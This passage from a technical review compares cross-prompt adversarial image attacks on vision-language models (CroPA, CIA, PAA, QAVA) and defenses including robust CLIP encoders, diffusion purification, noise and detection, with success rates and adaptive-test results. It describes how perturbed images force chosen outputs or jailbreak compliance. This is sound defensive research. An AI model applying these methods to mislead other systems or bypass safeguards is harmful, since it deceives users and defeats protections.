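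Differences in scoring could explain part of the sharp drop in CIA's success rate. Mittal and colleagues require an exact match and cut answers off after five tokens. Yang and colleagues define success only as misleading the model, and they present "A dog in this image" as a good result for the target "dog". An attack that encourages whole sentences about the target would lose many of its successes under exact matching. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because a looser rule should also have raised CroPA's rate in Yang and colleagues' tests, and that rate is lower than in the replication.

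Tuning is the remaining possible explanation. Yang and colleagues chose the weights of CIA's loss terms by comparing many combinations, but they don't report the settings they used for CroPA. With the target "unknown" on BLIP-2, their CroPA reached 0.56, far below the 0.86 that Luo and colleagues published. Mittal and colleagues give no settings for CIA, and their version of it does much worse than Multi-P, the simple baseline it was designed to beat. Yang's group probably ran CroPA below its best, and Mittal's group probably did the same with CIA. Neither ranking is reliable until someone runs both methods with their original authors' settings and the same scoring rule.

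Yang and colleagues' comparison of CroPA with Multi-P is more informative, because they had no stake in either. On BLIP-2, CroPA beat Multi-P on 19 of 21 words, and its average across all 21 was 0.20 higher. But on InstructBLIP, the averages were 0.41 and 0.39. On LLaVA they were 0.34 and 0.26, and Multi-P was well ahead on the names of common objects (0.68 against 0.53).

The small lead on InstructBLIP matches the pilot experiment by Fu and colleagues, where CroPA beat Multi-P by 3.5 percentage points. Two outside groups have now found that CroPA's prompt perturbations add little on this model.

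In the same pilot, Fu and colleagues' method, the Prompt-Agnostic Attack (PAA), succeeded in 100% of cases. PAA combines the gradients from several small groups of prompts before it changes the image, so that the gradients of conflicting prompts partly cancel out. PAA succeeded in fewer iterations than CroPA would need, but 200 iterations is a short run for CroPA, which might catch up in a longer one. Each PAA iteration also requires more gradient computations than a CroPA iteration.

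### Disturbing the features instead of the answer

CroPA, CIA and PAA are all designed to make the model produce a chosen text. In *QAVA* (query-agnostic visual attack), Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) wanted only wrong answers, and they left the language model out of the optimization. Their attack works on the Q-Former's 32 image vectors in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. They recorded the Q-Former's output for the clean photograph and a random question, which need not relate to the photograph. Then they altered the photograph to move the output as far as possible from the recorded one, measured by the mean squared difference. When they used several questions, they averaged the differences.

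They tested the attack on 32 images with 50 questions each. The score measures how well the model's answers agree with ten human answers per question, so a harmless change of wording is less likely to count as a successful attack than in CroPA's non-targeted test. The perturbation budget was 8/255, half of CroPA's usual budget. The table shows InstructBLIP's score, which is 78.0 on clean images, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

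| Random questions used | Attack on the final answer | Attack on the Q-Former's output |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| 25 | 54.5 | 44.1 |

The attack on the final answer is close to a non-targeted Multi-P and, like Multi-P, works better with more questions. With all 50 test questions, it brings the score down to 42.4. The attack on the Q-Former's output does almost as much damage with one unrelated question, and the number of questions hardly affects it.

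Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain why irrelevant questions work so well. In BLIP-2 the reason would be simple, because the 32 vectors don't depend on the prompt. In InstructBLIP they do, but much of what the Q-Former extracts may be the same for any question. Disturbing that common part would have the same effect under every prompt, like *a* in the toy example. If so, an attacker who only wants wrong answers has less need to optimize the image against prompts that are adjusted to counteract it.

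The damage varies by question type. With 25 questions, InstructBLIP's score falls from 94 to 73 on yes-or-no questions, and from 67 to 20 on questions whose answers aren't yes, no or a number. A model that can't make out the picture can still guess half of all yes-or-no answers correctly. Attacking the Q-Former did more damage than attacking the final answer on all four versions of InstructBLIP, but on only two of four versions of BLIP-2.

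The altered images transfer to related models much better than targeted CroPA images do. Those made on BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7b reduce the score of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7b to 44.9, the same score it gets on images made directly on it with ten questions. Forcing a particular word seems to depend on details of one model, whereas disturbing the image features harms any model that processes them in a similar way. The effect is smaller on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former. Its score falls from 78.3 to between 64 and 69, even with techniques added to improve transfer.

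Zhang and colleagues cite CroPA as an attack that makes models give answers such as "don't know", but they do not run it, so their results can't show which method is stronger. The methods also have different aims. Zhang and colleagues' attack scrambles features, which would not help an attacker who wants every user to read a specific word such as "bomb".

### Later attacks and newer models

*SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) applies cross-prompt attacks to medical VLMs, which answer questions about images such as scans. Like CroPA, it optimizes text and image against each other, but it changes the image's frequency components instead of its pixels. Its average success rate across three models and four datasets was 67%, compared with 62% for the baseline. The abstract doesn't identify the baseline, so the five-point gain may not be over CroPA.

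Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models*, try to make attacks transfer both to prompts the attacker has not seen and to models whose weights the attacker does not have. They try to increase the statistical dependence of the model's output on the adversarial part of the image and reduce its dependence on the original content. CIA similarly aims to remove the horse as well as add the poison. Zhao et al. (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, study a related problem in models such as Florence-2, which handle many visual tasks. Their attack changes what the model perceives in one region of the image, so that it misidentifies an object whatever the task.

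None of this shows how CroPA would fare against current commercial systems. The tests by Yang and colleagues and by Mittal and colleagues extend only as far as LLaVA, an open model family from 2023. Other kinds of adversarial image do work on some fairly recent commercial systems. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0, without access to their weights, but its attack is designed to transfer between models rather than between prompts.

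## Tests of defenses

Luo and colleagues tested one defense against CroPA, which was to rotate the image by a random angle before Flamingo processes it. The rotation had little effect, even though it moves the pixels and the perturbation is calculated pixel by pixel. CroPA's overall targeted ASR fell from 0.74 to 0.70 and Multi-P's from 0.62 to 0.54, relative losses of about 5% and 13%. CroPA's ASR fell most on classification prompts (from 0.70 to 0.61) and did not fall on captioning prompts.

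This test is weak evidence about defenses in general. It covers one transformation and one model, and the paper gives neither the range of angles nor the effect of rotation on answers about clean images. Luo and colleagues also optimized the altered images without any rotation. An attacker who expected rotation could optimize the perturbation to work on average over many angles, and would probably do better than 0.70. The test does suggest that this kind of rotation is a poor defense for Flamingo, since it failed even against an attacker who did not plan for it.

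In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to get past it. Defenses need such tests because attackers may find out how they work, and some defenses stop only attacks that weren't designed to get past them. The rotation test was not adaptive, so it would have given little evidence that rotation is a reliable defense even if CroPA's success rate had dropped to zero.

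### Adversarially trained vision encoders

One family of defenses replaces the VLM's vision encoder with one whose output changes little when the image is slightly altered. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this for CLIP, the vision encoder in OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. Their method, FARE, continues CLIP's training on altered images. For each clean image x, PGD searches within the budget for the altered version z whose features differ most from the original encoder's features for x. Training then adjusts the new encoder φ to reduce that difference, with φ₀ as the original encoder:

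minimize over φ: max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The new encoder's features stay close to the old ones, so it fits into an existing VLM without retraining the other parts. The additional training takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

The FARE objective contains no prompt, so in principle a robust encoder should work against cross-prompt attacks like CroPA as well as against attacks on a single question. The language model receives information from the image only through the vision encoder, so if the encoder's output hardly changes, changing the prompt should not make the attack work.

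Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six target sentences, including a false stock-market warning, each on 25 photographs. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on the original encoder and never on a FARE encoder trained at the same budget. The test was adaptive because they computed the gradients through the FARE encoder. They ran 10,000 steps per image and found the attack much less successful with 500, so a shorter test could have made a weak defense appear effective.

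The robust encoder makes the model worse on clean images. LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets fell from 76.2 to 65.0, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 53.0 to 47.5. The defense is also better at stopping an attacker from forcing a specific output than at keeping answers correct under attack. When the attacker only wanted to degrade the answers, with perturbations of up to 4/255, OpenFlamingo scored 14.3 with the FARE encoder and 0.4 with the original encoder.

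No one appears to have published a test of CroPA against FARE or its successors. FARE would probably stop CroPA at a perturbation size of 4/255, because the attacker in the FARE experiments knew the prompt, which is easier than finding one image that works under every prompt. However, a one-word target such as "unknown" may be easier to force than a sentence, and CroPA normally uses perturbations of 16/255, four times as large.

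Larger budgets weaken FARE considerably. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained it for higher-resolution images and found that targeted attacks on LLaVA largely succeeded at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues ran one experiment at 16/255, using images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests, compared with 12 when the images were unaltered. With FARE, it complied with 15, compared with 13. They warn that this result is preliminary and may overstate the protection. The attack also had a different goal from CroPA's, so the experiment doesn't show that FARE would prevent a fixed answer at that budget.

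Later work tries to improve on FARE. *AdPO* (2025) trains the encoder to favor correct outputs on clean images over the outputs that altered images cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to the training. Their method keeps the features of an altered image close to those of the clean image and its caption, and pushes them away from those of the most similar wrong caption. They report better results than earlier methods at a budget of 2/255, an eighth of CroPA's. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) links the loss of accuracy on clean images to changes in the encoder's deep layers and proposes a method that reduces this loss.

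Another approach requires more computation and gives up compatibility with the original CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) builds LLaVA around large encoders that were already adversarially trained, and *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses altered images both to train CLIP and to teach LLaVA to follow instructions. Malik and colleagues compared several such encoders with FARE. The table gives LLaVA's average scores on clean images and under their strongest attack at 8/255. The question scores are percentages, and the caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions.

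| Vision encoder | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Original CLIP | 54.5 | 0 | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 48.5 | 14.2 | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Large-scale adversarial training on images and text | 51.9 | 25.9 | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on altered images | 49.4 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 43.5 |

The newer encoders are better than FARE on both clean and altered images. They also suppressed targeted attacks at 8/255, the most encouraging result against CroPA. But 8/255 is half of CroPA's usual perturbation limit, and the best version still lost about two-fifths of its question-answering score under attack at that level. The important comparison, at 16/255, is missing, and CroPA is much weaker at 8/255.

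Zhang and colleagues, whose attack disturbs the Q-Former's output whatever the question, suggest two defenses in an appendix but test neither. One is adversarial training of the part that connects the vision encoder to the language model. This would take little compute because it leaves out the language model. Malik and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would work. When they trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model on altered images but kept the original CLIP encoder, the score on clean questions fell to 36.5 and the score under attack stayed at 0. LLaVA has no Q-Former, so the result may not carry over, but training the later parts of a model seems to achieve little if the encoder remains fragile.

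The other suggestion is to suppress the connecting part's output when a question has nothing to do with the image. That would hinder an attacker who optimizes on random questions. But Zhang and colleagues also tried questions written for each image, and these worked about as well, with InstructBLIP scoring 43.3 instead of 44.9, so an attacker could switch to relevant questions. CroPA's general questions, such as whether there are people sitting in the picture, are already reasonable to ask about almost any photograph.

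### Cleaning the image before the model sees it

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the image and leaves the VLM unchanged. DiffCAP, which Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, does this by first making the image worse:

1. Add a small amount of random noise to the image.
2. Compare the vision encoder's features with those from the previous step.
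3. Repeat until the features barely change from one step to the next, which suggests that the noise has overwhelmed the perturbation.
4. Use a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to restore a clean picture.

Earlier diffusion methods added the same amount of noise to every image. DiffCAP adjusts the amount, which saves time and preserves more of the picture when little noise is needed. Fu, Wu and colleagues report that it outperformed other defenses by a substantial margin in tests on three VLMs. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, enough noise restores a classifier's original label. The noise required grows with the size of the perturbation, so a CroPA image at 16/255 would need more than one at 4/255. More noise destroys more of the detail a user may ask about. The proof applies to classifiers that choose among fixed labels, not to the free-form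 answers that CroPA attacks.

Purification does not require retraining the VLM, but running a diffusion model on every image slows down each answer. It has also done poorly in adaptive tests, where the attacker knows about the defense. Fu, Wu and colleagues say earlier purifiers were especially vulnerable to such attackers and attribute this to the weaker image generators of the time.

Malik and colleagues tested a simpler version that adds random noise without removing it. On LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The improvement persisted when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies during optimization. But Malik and colleagues say it does not hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, so they recommend noise only where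 attackers don't know how the image is processed.

There seems to be no published test of noise, diffusion or compression against CroPA, so it is hard to say whether noise would stop it. Rotation did little, but noise changes pixel values directly and may disrupt a perturbation more. JPEG or other compression might also discard some of the perturbation along with fine detail. Results from the two studies are hard to compare, because Malik and colleagues measured the quality of answers at 8/255, while Luo and colleagues counted exact matches with a target at 16/255.

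### Detecting altered images

A detector would reject a suspicious image instead of repairing it. No published study appears to have tested one on CroPA, but Malik and colleagues found a difference that a detector might use. When they added noise, the original CLIP encoder's features changed much more for altered images than for clean ones. DiffCAP uses a related difference to decide when to stop adding noise. Neither group built a detector this way, and an attacker who knew about such a detector could try to make the altered image's features more stable under noise. The difference Malik and colleagues found also largely disappears with their robust encoder.

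Another weakness of targeted CroPA is that a successful image produces the same answer to every question. No one seems to have tested this as a means of detection, but a service could ask a few unrelated questions before trusting any answer. If the model replies "unknown" when asked how many windows there are, whether it is daytime and what the main subject is, something is probably wrong with the image. This check would require several extra model runs, and it would not detect a non-targeted attack, in which the wrong answers differ.

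### Rewording the question

CroPA's success rates suggest that rewording a prompt is a poor defense against it, though this inference does not come from a direct test. A reworded question is another unfamiliar prompt, and CroPA almost always works on Flamingo when the prompt is a question.

Malik and colleagues got a similar result when they tested modified prompts on LLaVA. They told the model that the image might be altered, or that it certainly was, or they put random characters or sentences before the instruction. With the original encoder, these changes helped only marginally against a strong attack, even though the attack was not designed to work across different wordings. An earlier study had found larger benefits, but against a weaker attack. Changing the task, for instance by asking for a caption, may help more on Flamingo but would make little difference on BLIP-2.

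### Using CroPA to protect private photographs

Luo and colleagues also propose using CroPA to protect privacy. People could alter their photographs before sharing them, so that a VLM would answer "unknown" when someone tried to extract personal information, such as the address and gender in the paper's illustration.

The main difficulty is that the person seeking the information chooses the model. Targeted CroPA images rarely work on other models, even related ones, so if a photograph is protected against one model, others could probably still read it, including models released after the owner shared it. The owner would also need the model's weights, so they could not design protection directly for most commercial systems. Luo and colleagues suggest that future versions could optimize the image by querying a model instead of computing gradients, but they did not try this.

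Using CroPA to protect private information in images also requires a higher success rate than using it to attack a model. Misleading a model on 74% of prompts is a good result for an attacker, but someone trying to extract information needs only one prompt that works. On Flamingo, CroPA failed to produce its target output for about two-thirds of captioning prompts, and even an imperfect caption might reveal where a photograph was taken. The experiments used ordinary MS-COCO scenes and did not measure how much private information the model could still reveal.

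Owners who don't need the model to answer "unknown" might do better with a perturbation that degrades its answers, because this kind of perturbation transfers more easily to other models. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave them to LLaVA, which has the same vision encoder. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5, compared with 115.5 on clean images. But the model would then give false answers about the people in the photograph, which could harm them in other ways. The protection would also be easy to remove, since LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same altered images when a FARE encoder replaced the original.
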